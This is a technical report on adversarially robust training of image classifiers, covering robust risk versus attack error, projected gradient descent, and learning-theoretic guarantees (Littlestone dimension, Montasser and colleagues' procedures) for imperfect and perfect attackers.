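# Adversarial robustness before release: what can be guaranteed when the attacker used in training is imperfect

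## Training a robust model before release: the problem and its terms

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Most research concerns image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. A classifier may label nearly every picture in its test set correctly and still mislabel most of them after changes too faint for a person to notice. A model is adversarially robust to the extent that its answers stay correct under such changes. The standard way to make a model robust is adversarial training, in which a developer runs an attack program against the model throughout training and trains the model to give the correct labels for the altered inputs the attack finds.

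The developer also uses an attack program, often a stronger one, to test the finished model before release. Practical attack programs miss some of the altered inputs that fool the model. Errors on those inputs are not corrected in training or detected in testing, and somebody else may find them later. To describe the released model accurately, a developer has to distinguish how often it can be fooled at all from how often a particular attack program fools it.

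### Small changes with large effects

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, assign a photograph to a different class by changing each pixel value by at most 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. A simpler model, a logistic regression that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate, got 99% of them wrong when each pixel could change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

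Their explanation uses a model whose score is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m. Moving every input by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by ε·m·n. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though each input changes by only ε, and even a 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 inputs.

Random changes do far less damage, because their effects on the sum largely cancel. They also help little in training. In the same experiments, a network trained on randomly perturbed digits still got 86.2% of attacked digits wrong, compared with 89.4% for a network with no such training and 17.9% for one trained on attacked digits. Random testing can also miss rare failures. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing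 the failure. Both training and testing therefore need a program that searches for failures.

### What the attacker may do

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker may change, know and compute. Carlini and colleagues also include the attacker's goal. Some attackers want any wrong answer, while others want a specific one. The maker of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that are classified as harmless. In this report, any wrong answer counts as a success for the attacker.

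The perturbation set U(x) makes the first of these assumptions exact. It contains all the altered versions of an input x that an attacker may submit. In the standard case for images it is

```
U(x) = { z : |z_i − x_i| ≤ ε for every pixel value i }
```

so every pixel value may move, each by at most ε. Mathematicians call this set the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x. The most common benchmark uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, with ε = 8/255. A pixel value has 256 possible levels, and the attacker may shift each one by up to 8 of them.

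This set stands in for changes that do not alter what the picture shows, but it can include some that do and it omits some that do not. If ε is too large, the task becomes impossible. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) notes that an attacker who may move each value by more than half the full scale can turn any picture uniform grey. Even 8/255 may be slightly too large. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) estimated from a small study with human viewers that about 10% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fitted their original labels. A benchmark that still uses those labels will count some reasonable answers as errors. The set also excludes changes available to real attackers, such as rotating a picture or putting a sticker on an object.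 Carlini and colleagues still defend studying small bounded changes, because a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. A model that withstands them may still fail under other changes, so a claim of robustness covers only the changes in the U(x) used.

The usual assumption is a white-box attacker, who knows the model's complete design and all its parameters. If the attacker were assumed to know less, the defence would depend on keeping details of the model secret, and those details can leak.

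### Robust risk and attack error

Let h be the model, (x, y) a random input with its correct label, and A an attacker, meaning a procedure that takes a model and a labelled input and returns an altered input meant to fool the model. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, define two quantities, which in slightly simplified notation are

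```
robust risk    R(h)     = Pr[ h(z) ≠ y for at least one z in U(x) ]
attack error   err_A(h) = Pr[ h(A(h, x, y)) ≠ y ]
```

The robust risk is the probability that a random input has at least one misclassified member in its perturbation set. It depends on the model, the data and U, but not on the attacker. The attack error is the probability that attacker A succeeds on a random input. If A makes random choices, the probability is also taken over those choices.

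The attack error can never exceed the robust risk as long as A stays inside U(x). Suppose A succeeds on some input. It has then returned a z in U(x) that the model misclassifies, so U(x) has a misclassified member, and the same input counts towards the robust risk. Every success of A is therefore also an instance of the event that the robust risk measures. The difference between the two has an exact meaning:

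```
R(h) − err_A(h) = Pr[ U(x) has a misclassified member, but A misses ]
```

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a version of this difference for general loss functions and calls it the model's obscurity to the attacker. The paper also points out that attack error behaves differently from the error rate on fresh test data, which is right on average and gets closer to the truth with more data. An attack error is too low on average whenever the attacker misses anything, and a larger test set only gives a more precise estimate of the same too-low number.

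Published results usually give accuracies instead of errors. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly after a named attack. It is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy on those inputs, and how tight the bound is depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that scored 87.3% on unaltered images. At ε = 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against a seven-step attack and 45.8% against a twenty-step attack. Its true robust accuracy on those images was therefore at most 45.8%.

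Results have improved since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every entry with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. The most robust model kept 75.28% accuracy under attack at 8/255. On unaltered images it scored 93.6%, about six points below the best ordinary classifier. The leading model therefore still fails on about a quarter of the test images under attack, and this is a lower bound because stronger attacks might cause more errors.

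### An example with two coordinates

A model with two inputs, x1 and x2, is enough to show how an attacker can fail. The model computes the score 2·x1 − x2 and answers "positive" when the score is above zero. The input is (0.5, 0.4), its correct label is positive, and the attacker may change each coordinate by at most 0.25. The perturbation set is therefore the square with x1 between 0.25 and 0.75 and x2 between 0.15 and 0.65.

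On the unaltered input the score is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, well above zero, so the model is correct. An attacker that changes only x1, the coordinate with the larger weight, does best by lowering it to 0.25, which brings the score to 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The score is still positive, so this attacker finds no failure. An attacker that also raises x2 to 0.65 brings the score to 0.5 − 0.65 = −0.15, and the model is wrong. If the data consisted of this one input, the first attacker's attack error would be 0 and the robust risk would be 1, the largest possible gap.

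Random guessing helps little. The misclassified points form a small triangle in one corner, 2.25% of the square's area, and a hundred independent guesses would all miss it about one time in ten. With more coordinates, the failing region can be a far smaller share of the space. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that the problem is general. If an attack samples a given number of points independently from a smooth distribution, there are models that fail on some inputs but pass the attack with probability as close to 1 as one likes.

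For this model, though, the worst change can be calculated exactly, because the score is a weighted sum. The worst change moves each coordinate by the full ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Here that is 0.25 × (2 + 1) = 0.75, so the score falls from 0.6 to −0.15. An attacker that uses this formula is a perfect attacker, meaning that it finds a misclassified member of U(x) whenever one exists and otherwise reports that none exists. If it reports none, the model is correct on the whole of U(x). An imperfect attacker may miss a misclassified member, so its failure to find one does not by itself prove the model correct. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that their one-step attack is exact for logistic regression, because it moves every coordinate by ε according to the sign of the slope, and the slope of a weighted sum is the same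 everywhere.

### Projected gradient descent

In a deep network the slope changes from point to point, and the usual attack recomputes it as it goes. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, adds a change δ to the input and improves it step by step. For the standard image set, following the version in Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, it runs like this:

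```
1   δ ← a random change with every |δ_i| ≤ ε
2   repeat K times:
3       g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to δ
4       δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
5       δ ← δ with every coordinate clipped to [−ε, ε]
6   return x + δ
```

Line 1 picks a starting point inside the perturbation set. In line 3, θ stands for the model's parameters and L for its loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. The gradient g shows, for each pixel value, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. Line 4 moves every pixel value by the same step α in the direction that raises the loss. Line 5, the projection, moves any coordinate that has gone beyond ε back to the limit, so the result stays inside U(x). For images, a further clip keeps every pixel value within its valid range. The name includes "descent" because the procedure raises the loss by descending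 on its negative.

In the two-coordinate model, raising the loss means lowering the score, so every PGD step decreases x1 and increases x2. With α = 0.1 and a start at the unaltered input, the first step reaches (0.4, 0.5), with score 0.3, and the second reaches (0.3, 0.6), with score 0. The third step would land outside the square, at (0.2, 0.7), so the projection moves it back to the corner (0.25, 0.65). This corner is the worst point in the square, with score −0.15.

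PGD can fail on a deep network for two reasons. First, the loss in line 3 is a surrogate, normally cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label. PGD needs a smooth loss because the error count is constant almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero there. But the change that raises cross-entropy fastest may not change the model's answer. Second, PGD uses only the gradient at the current point. It may stop at a local maximum when there is a higher one elsewhere in U(x), or the gradient may be too small or erratic to guide the search.

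Mądry and colleagues tested how serious this is by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different points with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attacker restricted to gradients will do significantly better than PGD. They added that isolated points with a much higher loss might still exist. Their evidence therefore bears on the robust risk only to the extent that gradient methods find the points with the highest loss.

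A further complication, raised by Montasser and colleagues, is that an attacker's strength depends on the model it attacks. The attacker that changes only x1 always searches the same line segment, so a developer knows exactly what it does not search. Because PGD follows a different path for every model, training changes which points it visits. A falling attack error can therefore mean that the failures are disappearing or that PGD is becoming less able to reach them.

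### The objective of adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues put training and attack into a single formula, which most later work has adopted:

```
minimise over θ:   E over (x, y) [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]
```

E is the average over the data, and S is the set of allowed changes δ, so x + δ ranges over U(x). The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change that gives the current model the highest loss. The outer minimum is the developer's problem of choosing parameters that make this highest loss low on average.

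If a developer could solve the inner problem exactly, a low enough maximum would guarantee that no allowed change can fool the model on that input. Suppose the maximum cross-entropy over U(x) is below the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Then the model gives the correct label a probability above one half at the worst point of U(x), and therefore at every other point too.

In practice, developers use PGD to approximate the maximum. For each batch of training inputs, the developer runs the attack against the current parameters, replaces the inputs with the attack's outputs, and takes an ordinary training step on those. The measured loss is the loss at the points PGD found. The true maximum may be higher, so the guarantee does not carry over. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that ten PGD steps, a common choice on CIFAR-10, multiply the compute for each training step by about nine. This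 limits how thorough an attack the developer can run during training.

### Why a perfect attacker is usually out of reach

Checking every altered image is infeasible, because with 17 possible levels for each of 3,072 pixel values, a CIFAR-10 image has up to about 10^3780 altered versions at 8/255. A faster method would have to exploit the structure of the network. However, *Reluplex* (2017) showed that checking even simple properties of networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, is NP-complete, and no known algorithm for such problems is fast on every instance. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proved that the attacker's problem, deciding whether a given input has a misclassified neighbour within ε, is also NP-complete.

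Proving the opposite, that no such neighbour exists, is coNP-complete. A reader of a test report can easily check a successful attack by running the model on the altered input and looking at the answer, but in general there is no known short piece of evidence that would let them check that there are no failures.

These are worst-case results, and their proofs use networks built to compute logical formulas, which hardly resemble those a developer would train. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows that exact checking stays hard after random noise disturbs the weights, so the difficulty does not come only from precisely chosen weights. However, this result also starts from specially built networks and leaves open how hard trained networks are to check.

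For small trained networks, it is sometimes feasible to determine exactly whether an image has an adversarial example within ε, and then to count the images where PGD misses one. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) describes an exact search that did this for every test image on several classifiers of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The rows below are for one architecture with 4,804 ReLUs, trained separately for each ε by a method that does not use PGD.

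| ε | Errors that PGD found | Errors that exist | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 0.27 points |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 1.14 points |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 3.09 points |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 9.76 points |

The second column gives PGD's attack error on the test images, and the third gives the robust risk on the same images. The two were close at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 0.4 PGD missed about one in five of the vulnerable images. A small network trained with PGD had a modest gap at ε = 0.1, with an attack error of 9.03% and a robust risk of 9.74%. The gap could be larger or smaller in large networks, and nobody can compute their robust risk to check. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), exact methods of this kind can handle only up to a few thousand ReLUs, and the networks in use are still much larger than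 those that can be fully verified. Certificates, which are proofs that particular inputs are safe, can be computed for some larger models, but their conservative bounds leave many inputs undecided.

### Train, test, ship

In what Montasser and colleagues call "train-then-ship", the developer specifies a threat model, trains against an attacker, tests the result, and releases a model that will not change afterwards. Gowal and colleagues' work on CIFAR-10 is an example. They fixed ε at 8/255 and trained with ten PGD steps of size 2/255. During training they ran a forty-step PGD attack on 1,024 held-out images and kept the version of the model that did best. They then evaluated on the full test set with stronger attacks that used 100 or 200 steps and several restarts each. In the basic setting, without additional data, the models reached about 51% robust accuracy. They released the finished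 models online for anyone to download.

This procedure uses three imperfect attackers of increasing strength. The model is fixed after release, but attackers can run more steps, choose another surrogate loss, or design an attack for this specific model with access to all its parameters. The definitions allow a new attacker to have a far higher attack error than an earlier one on the same model.

The alternative is to keep training after release. In the version that Montasser and colleagues study, an attacker tries to alter each input in a stream so that the current model mislabels it. Each time the attacker succeeds, the developer sees the altered input, learns its correct label and updates the model. The measure of performance is the total number of successful attacks over the model's lifetime, and an attacker who changes methods gives the developer new examples to train on. This approach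 suits a model that runs on the developer's own servers, or on devices that accept updates, provided that somebody notices the attacks. It is hardly possible for a model whose parameters strangers have already downloaded. Each repair also comes only after a real failure, which is tolerable for a spam filter but much less so where a single error can be catastrophic.

A developer who ships a fixed model therefore has to decide before release what the evidence supports. Suppose the attacker used in training now succeeds on only one input in a hundred. The strongest claim would be that only about one input in a hundred has any misclassified member in its perturbation set. This does not follow, because in the two-coordinate model an attacker failed every time on an input whose perturbation set did contain a misclassified member. A much weaker claim is that the same attacker will fail about as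 often on new inputs. Even this needs an argument, because the developer trained the model against that attacker on a limited set of inputs. Claims about whole families of attackers, such as all those that use gradients, fall between these two in strength. The question is which of these claims are justified when a model withstands an imperfect attacker, and what further evidence would justify the others.

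## A guarantee against the attacker used in training

The most modest claim about a model that has withstood an imperfect attacker is that the same attacker will do no better on new inputs. Ordinary adversarial training does not guarantee even this. In 2021 Montasser and colleagues knew of no theorem showing that it does, and they cited a 2018 observation that networks trained to resist PGD did not stay resistant when PGD attacked new inputs. They therefore designed a different training procedure and proved the claim for it.

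Their setting is simpler than most image classification. There are two labels, the developer fixes a class H of predictors in advance, and labelled examples arrive independently from one unchanging distribution. The attacker A may be imperfect and may make random choices. The developer must be able to run A, but need not know the perturbation set or how A searches it. The theorem promises that the procedure will produce a predictor ĥ with

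```
err_A(ĥ) ≤ ε    with probability at least 1 − δ
```

Here ε is the tolerated rate of successful attacks (earlier it was the size of a perturbation), and δ is the chance that the procedure goes wrong because of an unlucky sample. The number of attacks is at most on the order of (lit/ε)·log(lit/δ), where lit is the Littlestone dimension of H.

### The Littlestone dimension

The Littlestone dimension of H is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best possible learner in the following game. In each round, the opponent names an input, the learner guesses its label, and the opponent reveals the correct one. The opponent may choose any inputs and labels, provided that at least one predictor in H fits everything revealed so far.

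Suppose the inputs are the positions 1 to 7 on a line, and H contains the eight predictors that answer "negative" before some position t and "positive" from t onwards, with t running from 1 to 8. The opponent names position 4 and contradicts whatever the learner guesses, which leaves four predictors that fit. If the revealed label was positive, t is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so the opponent names position 2 and contradicts the learner again. Two predictors remain, and a third forced mistake leaves one. A learner who always guesses with the majority of the remaining predictors rules out at least half of them with each mistake, so it never makes a fourth. The Littlestone dimension of H is therefore 3.

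The majority argument works for any finite class, so the Littlestone dimension is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of predictors. The Littlestone dimension can be much larger than the VC dimension, the usual measure of how much data a class needs without an attacker. The eight predictors have VC dimension 1 because none of them labels, for example, position 2 positive and position 5 negative. If t can be any real number, the VC dimension is still 1, but the Littlestone dimension is infinite because the opponent can keep halving the remaining interval forever.

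For infinite classes with a finite Littlestone dimension, the learner needs a better method than counting predictors. Nick Littlestone introduced one in 1987, the Standard Optimal Algorithm. *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) recounts that this algorithm never makes more mistakes than the Littlestone dimension of the class. It keeps every predictor that fits the labels so far. When a new input arrives, it splits these predictors into two groups by the label they give and guesses the label of the group with the larger Littlestone dimension.

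Each mistake then lowers the dimension of the remaining class by at least one, which *Model Theory and Machine Learning* (2018) leaves as an easy exercise. Suppose both groups had the same dimension d as the whole class. The opponent could choose the new input, force a mistake on it, and then force d more from whichever group was left. That would make d + 1 mistakes in a class that allows only d, so at least one group must have a dimension smaller than d. After a wrong guess, the learner is left with that group.

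### The training procedure

Montasser and colleagues turn a learner of this kind into a procedure that finishes before release. In slightly simplified form it runs as follows:

```
1   h ← the online learner's first predictor;  run ← 0
2   repeat:
3       take a fresh labelled example (x, y)
4       z ← A(h, x, y)
5       if h(z) ≠ y:  give (z, y) to the online learner
6                     h ← its new predictor;  run ← 0
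7       otherwise:    run ← run + 1
8       if run has reached (1/ε)·log(lit/δ):  stop and output h
```

The developer attacks the current predictor on an example not yet used in training. If the attack succeeds, the learner receives the altered input with its correct label and revises the predictor. If the attack fails, the predictor stays the same and the developer adds one to the count of attacks it has survived. The procedure ends with the first predictor that survives enough attacks in a row. Ordinary adversarial training instead updates the parameters after every batch, whether or not the attacks succeeded, and reuses the same images many times.

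### Why the bound holds

Let s be the required length of the run. The proof first assumes that some member of H labels all the altered inputs correctly. The online learner then makes at most lit mistakes. It changes its predictor only after a mistake, so there are at most lit + 1 predictors, including the initial one. Each uses at most s examples, because one successful attack replaces the predictor and s failed attacks end the procedure. The procedure therefore takes at most (lit + 1)·s attacks.

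It remains to show that the survivor is probably good. Call a predictor bad if its attack error is above ε. Against a bad predictor, A fails on a fresh example with probability below 1 − ε. The chance that a bad predictor survives s independent examples is therefore at most

```
(1 − ε)^s  ≤  e^(−εs)
```

If s is (1/ε)·ln((lit + 1)/δ), the right-hand side equals δ/(lit + 1). By the union bound, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. There are at most lit + 1 predictors, so the chance that any bad one survives its run is at most δ. The procedure outputs only a predictor that has survived, so with probability at least 1 − δ, that predictor's attack error is at most ε.

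Each run must use fresh examples because the proof multiplies their probabilities, which requires independent trials. Fresh examples meet this requirement because the predictor depends on everything the learner saw before the run began, but not on the examples that arrive during it. The learner may already have corrected the mistakes that A would find on old examples, so a failed attack on those is poor evidence about new inputs.

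Using the same examples to choose among many predictors causes a similar error. A predictor with an attack error of 1% has about a 0.24% chance of surviving 600 attacks. If a developer tried a thousand such predictors on the same 600 examples, two or three would likely survive by luck. The union bound accounts for this only if it counts every predictor that could have survived.

### Two worked cases

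With lit = 20, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the required run is 100·ln(400), or about 600 failed attacks in a row. Twenty such runs make about 12,000 attacks, and the final run brings the worst case to about 12,600. Montasser and colleagues omit the final run from their step count, but they ask for a sample of about 24,000 examples, which is more than enough.

Another small error affects the length of the run. The algorithm uses lit inside the logarithm, but the last line of the proof, printed in full in Montasser's *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), uses lit + 1. With a run of 600, the bound on the chance of a bad result is 21 × 0.24%, or about 5.05%, just above the promised 5%. A run of 605 brings the bound within 5%.

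The worst case occurs only if almost every predictor withstands nearly 600 attacks before it fails. A predictor with an attack error of 10% fails after ten attacks on average, so twenty such predictors would use about 200 examples, and the whole procedure would take around 800.

To support the same claim about a single finished model, a developer would need only about 300 failed attacks on held-out inputs. Training requires a longer run because it may try up to 21 predictors, but the theorem also guarantees that training will arrive at a predictor that passes, which a test alone cannot guarantee.

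A neural network with a million 32-bit weights has 32 million bits of weights, so there are at most 2^32,000,000 such networks, and the Littlestone dimension is at most 3.2 × 10^7. With the same ε and δ, the required run is about 2,030 attacks, little more than three times as long as before, because its length depends only on the logarithm of the dimension. But the worst-case number of runs grows in proportion to the dimension, which brings the worst-case total to about 6.5 × 10^10 attacks. Each attack needs a new labelled example, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, less than a millionth of that total. The true dimension may be lower than this crude bound, but nobody has a practical way to compute it for such a network.

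The larger obstacle is the online learner. A majority vote over all the networks that fit the data would satisfy the mistake bound, but each guess could require consulting up to 2^32,000,000 networks. Gradient training is computationally feasible but has no known mistake bound of this kind, since a step that corrects one altered input can make the network wrong on others. PGD also could not attack the majority vote, because the vote returns only a label and has no useful gradient. Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may not be easy to implement yet, and they ask how such predictors would be given to an attacker in practice.

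Without the limit on numerical precision, even a finite bound requires further assumptions. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel, 2025) studies networks whose units output only a sign. An opponent can force unlimited mistakes even when the network has only one input and one output unit, unless every input keeps some minimum distance, called the margin γ, from the point where the answer changes. If all inputs keep a margin at the first-layer units of the network to be learned, the number of mistakes is finite, but for some networks it grows exponentially with the number of input units. If the margin holds at every unit in all L layers, the bound is on the order of 1/γ^(4L+2), ignoring logarithmic factors. For three layers and γ = 0.1, that is 10^14. In adversarial training, A chooses the altered inputs and need not keep them away from these boundaries.

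### What the class must contain

The proof assumed that some member of H labels all the altered inputs correctly. A learning problem with such a predictor is called realizable, but the word can refer to different kinds of error. Montasser and colleagues state the theorem requiring only that the attack error can be brought down to zero within H, but their proof requires that the robust risk can be brought down to zero within H. The 2023 thesis repeats both versions.

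The weaker condition is not enough. Zero attack error means that a predictor h* withstands attacks aimed at h* itself, but A aims each altered input at the learner's current predictor, and h* may be wrong on those inputs.

A class of two predictors shows how the procedure can fail. Every example is the same input x with the label "positive", and the attacker may submit either x or one altered version, a. Both predictors, h1 and h2, label x correctly and a wrongly, and they differ only on some unrelated input. The attacker A returns a when it attacks h1, but misses a and returns x when it attacks h2. The attack error of h2 is therefore zero, so the condition in the theorem holds.

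Suppose the procedure starts with h1. A returns a, and the learner receives a with the label "positive". No predictor in H gives a that label, so the mistake bound no longer applies. The learner may then do anything, including returning h1 every time, and A succeeds against h1 on every example.

Zero robust risk rules this out. If h* is correct on all of U(x), and A only returns inputs in U(x), then h* is correct on whatever A returns, whichever predictor A was attacking. h* only needs to be correct on the inputs that A will return during training, but a developer cannot check this in advance because those inputs depend on predictors the learner has not yet produced. It is therefore safest to read the theorem as assuming the condition used in its proof, that H contains predictors with robust risk zero or arbitrarily close to zero.

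No known network comes near this on CIFAR-10. The best model in Bunzel's survey fails on about a quarter of the test images under attack. If each attack succeeds with probability one quarter, the chance that 600 attacks in a row fail is about 10^−75, so the procedure would in effect never stop.

The mistake bound also fails in the agnostic case, where no predictor in the class needs to fit all the labels, because the opponent can force more errors. *Mistake-bounded online learning with operation caps* (Geneson, Li and Tang, 2025) quotes a bound by Filmus and colleagues for two labels. If the best predictor in the class disagrees with the correct labels on at most η inputs, the best learner makes at most 2η mistakes plus a term of the order of lit + √(lit·η). When even the best predictor consistently fails against a fixed share of attacks, η can grow with the length of the stream, and so can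 the number of updates. A developer could accept a low rate of successful attacks instead of requiring an unbroken run of failed ones, but the proof does not cover that criterion.

### A model that only defeats A

Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to attacker A. Suppose the learner's first predictor is the two-coordinate model from the previous section, with its single input and an attacker A that changes only x1. A fails every time, so the procedure stops after 600 attacks and outputs that model. Its attack error is 0, as guaranteed, but its robust risk is 1.

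H may well contain a better predictor. A model whose score is x1 is correct on the whole perturbation set, because x1 is at least 0.25 there. If H contains this model, the problem is realizable in the strong sense, but the procedure does not favour the robust model over one that merely makes A fail. A deep network can also make PGD fail if its gradients lead the search away from the inputs it misclassifies.

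So the guarantee puts no upper limit on robust risk. It does not even cover a stronger version of the same attack. PGD with seven steps and PGD with twenty count as different attackers in the theorem, and the twenty-step attack fooled the network of Mądry and colleagues more often.

The guarantee also doesn't cover attackers that learn. The attacker A is given the current predictor, so it can alter an input differently for each model, but its method must stay fixed. The proof treats the attacks in a run as independent trials with the same chance of success. An attacker that improves with each attempt breaks this assumption, because its early failures are weak evidence about its later chances. Once the model is public, such an attacker can study it indefinitely.

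Montasser and colleagues concede that a different attack may easily defeat a model trained against a specific one, citing Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018). They reply that the procedure can turn any new attack into a defence. A developer who learns of an attack B can replace A with B and train again, without redesigning the method or knowing how B works.

The developer can do this without giving up protection against A. A combined attacker can run A first, then B if A fails. It succeeds whenever either of them does, so if training reduces its attack error to ε, the separate attack errors of A and B are each at most ε. The Littlestone dimension depends only on H, so the number of rounds in the bound stays the same, but each attack takes more computation. The same construction works for any finite list of attackers, provided that H contains a predictor that is correct on everything they return.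 AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, could serve as such an attacker.

This answers the objection only for attacks the developer already has. An attack invented after release can do harm before anyone trains a new model to resist it, and the new model doesn't protect copies of the old one. Montasser and colleagues also bound the total number of successful attacks when the model can change after release, but that bound applies to a series of models rather than a single one.

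### Which questions remain open

Montasser and colleagues ask when robustness against the attacker used in training extends to a different attacker at test time. Later work gives partial answers, mostly about different perturbation sets rather than different attack programs. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) gives a negative result for a learner that can check whether its predictor agrees with the truth everywhere within a certain radius of a training point. If this radius is smaller than the attacker's, then for many classes of predictors no amount of data guarantees robust learning under every distribution. Searching a smaller neighbourhood completely is therefore not enough in general, and any positive result needs an assumption about the data or the predictors.

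*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) bounds how much a model's loss can rise when it is attacked under a stronger threat model than the one used in training. The bound depends on the predictor, specifically on how far its internal features can move under the allowed changes. Penalising this movement during training improved robustness to unforeseen attacks in the paper's experiments. But the bound involves the largest movement over a whole perturbation set, and for a deep network an ordinary search may miss that maximum, just as PGD may miss the highest loss.

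Montasser and colleagues show that, with a perfect attacker, the amount of data can depend on the VC dimension instead of the Littlestone dimension, which can be far larger. The Littlestone dimension must still be finite because the number of attacks depends on it. They report that the same approach does not work with an imperfect attacker. Lechner, Pathak and Urner (2023), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets*, assume that the developer knows a family of possible perturbation sets that includes the true one. If the sets are nested, like balls of increasing radius, a finite VC dimension is enough in the realizable case without any attacker, even if the Littlestone dimension is infinite. For the agnostic case, they add a perfect attacker.

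*Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) drops the assumption that clean examples come from a fixed distribution and lets an opponent choose them as well. When the learner knows the perturbation set, the paper bounds the number of mistakes in the realizable case and the excess over the best predictor in the class in the agnostic case. It also bounds the number of mistakes in the realizable case when the learner knows only that the set is one of finitely many. It leaves open the case where the learner knows nothing about the set and can only consult an oracle, such as an attack program.

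None of these results settles the agnostic case for an imperfect attacker, or shows that the VC dimension could replace the Littlestone dimension there. Montasser's thesis also repeats the same questions about attackers that change over time and about families of attackers. A guarantee against all attacks that use gradients would be much more useful to a developer than one against a single version of PGD, but it is still unclear what kind of access to attackers during training would be enough to prove it.

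## What a perfect attacker, or updates after release, would add

A perfect attacker fixes the main weakness of the previous guarantee, because training can no longer end with a model that the attacker cannot fool but that is not robust. Against the two-coordinate model, it would find a misclassified point near the corner (0.25, 0.65), and the developer would have to correct the model there. Montasser and colleagues prove that a developer with a perfect attacker can bound the robust risk itself, still without a description of the perturbation set. Nobody has such an attacker for a large network, but the theorems are still informative because any difficulty that remains in them must have a cause other than weak attacks.

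### Cycling until no attack succeeds

The simplest algorithm, CycleRobust, goes through the training set again and again:

```
1   h ← the online learner's first predictor
2   repeat:
3       clean ← true
4       for each training example (x, y):
5           ask the perfect attacker for a misclassified z in U(x)
6           if it returns one:  give (z, y) to the online learner
7                               h ← its new predictor;  clean ← false
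8   until clean is true
9   output h
```

As before, the online learner makes at most lit mistakes if some predictor in H has robust risk zero. Every pass except the last contains at least one mistake. With m training examples, the algorithm therefore needs at most m·(lit + 1) calls to the attacker. (Montasser and colleagues give m·lit, which leaves out the final clean pass.)

When CycleRobust stops, its predictor is correct on the whole perturbation set of every training example. Extending this to new inputs requires a proof, because the algorithm has used the same examples many times. The proof uses the fact that the final predictor depends on at most k = lit of the examples, the ones on which an attack succeeded. Running the algorithm without the other examples would produce the same predictor.

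Divide the m examples into 2k equal groups. The influential examples lie in at most k of them, so at least half of the data had no influence on the predictor and can serve as a test set. A predictor with robust risk above ε passes m/2 independent tests with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m/2). There are fewer than 4^k ways to choose k groups out of 2k, so the union bound gives

```
Pr[ R(h) > ε ]  ≤  4^k · e^(−εm/2)
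```

This is at most δ if m is (2/ε)·(k·ln 4 + ln(1/δ)). With lit = 20, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, as in the earlier example, CycleRobust needs about 6,150 examples and at most 130,000 calls. The procedure for an imperfect attacker needed at most 12,600 attacks, but its bound covered only that attacker, while CycleRobust's bound covers every attacker that stays inside U(x).

### The price of not knowing the perturbation set

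A small test case uses the eight threshold predictors on positions 1 to 7, each of which answers "positive" from some position t onwards. The data are two equally likely examples, position 1 labelled "negative" and position 7 labelled "positive". The attacker may move the first to any position up to 5 and the second to position 6, so only the predictor with t = 6 is robust.

A learner that follows the majority of the eight predictors starts by answering "positive" from position 5 upward. The attacker returns position 5 for the negative example, which leaves t = 6, 7 or 8. The majority now answers "positive" from position 7 upward, and the attacker returns position 6 for the positive example, which leaves only t = 6. The attacker finds no errors in the next pass, and CycleRobust stops after four calls.

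Montasser and colleagues use the same kind of problem to show that no learner can avoid the dependence on the Littlestone dimension. There are n thresholds, and the learner knows both examples and their probabilities, but not the cut that separates the two perturbation sets. Any threshold that does not match the cut has a robust risk of at least 1/2. The attacker is perfect, but always returns the misclassified position closest to the original. If the learner tries threshold s, an attack on the negative example either returns s, which shows only that the cut lies further on, or reports no failure, which shows that it does not. Each call therefore answers one yes-or-no question. An attacker that returned the furthest misclassified position could reveal the cut at once, but a guarantee for every perfect attacker must also cover the one that returns the closest.

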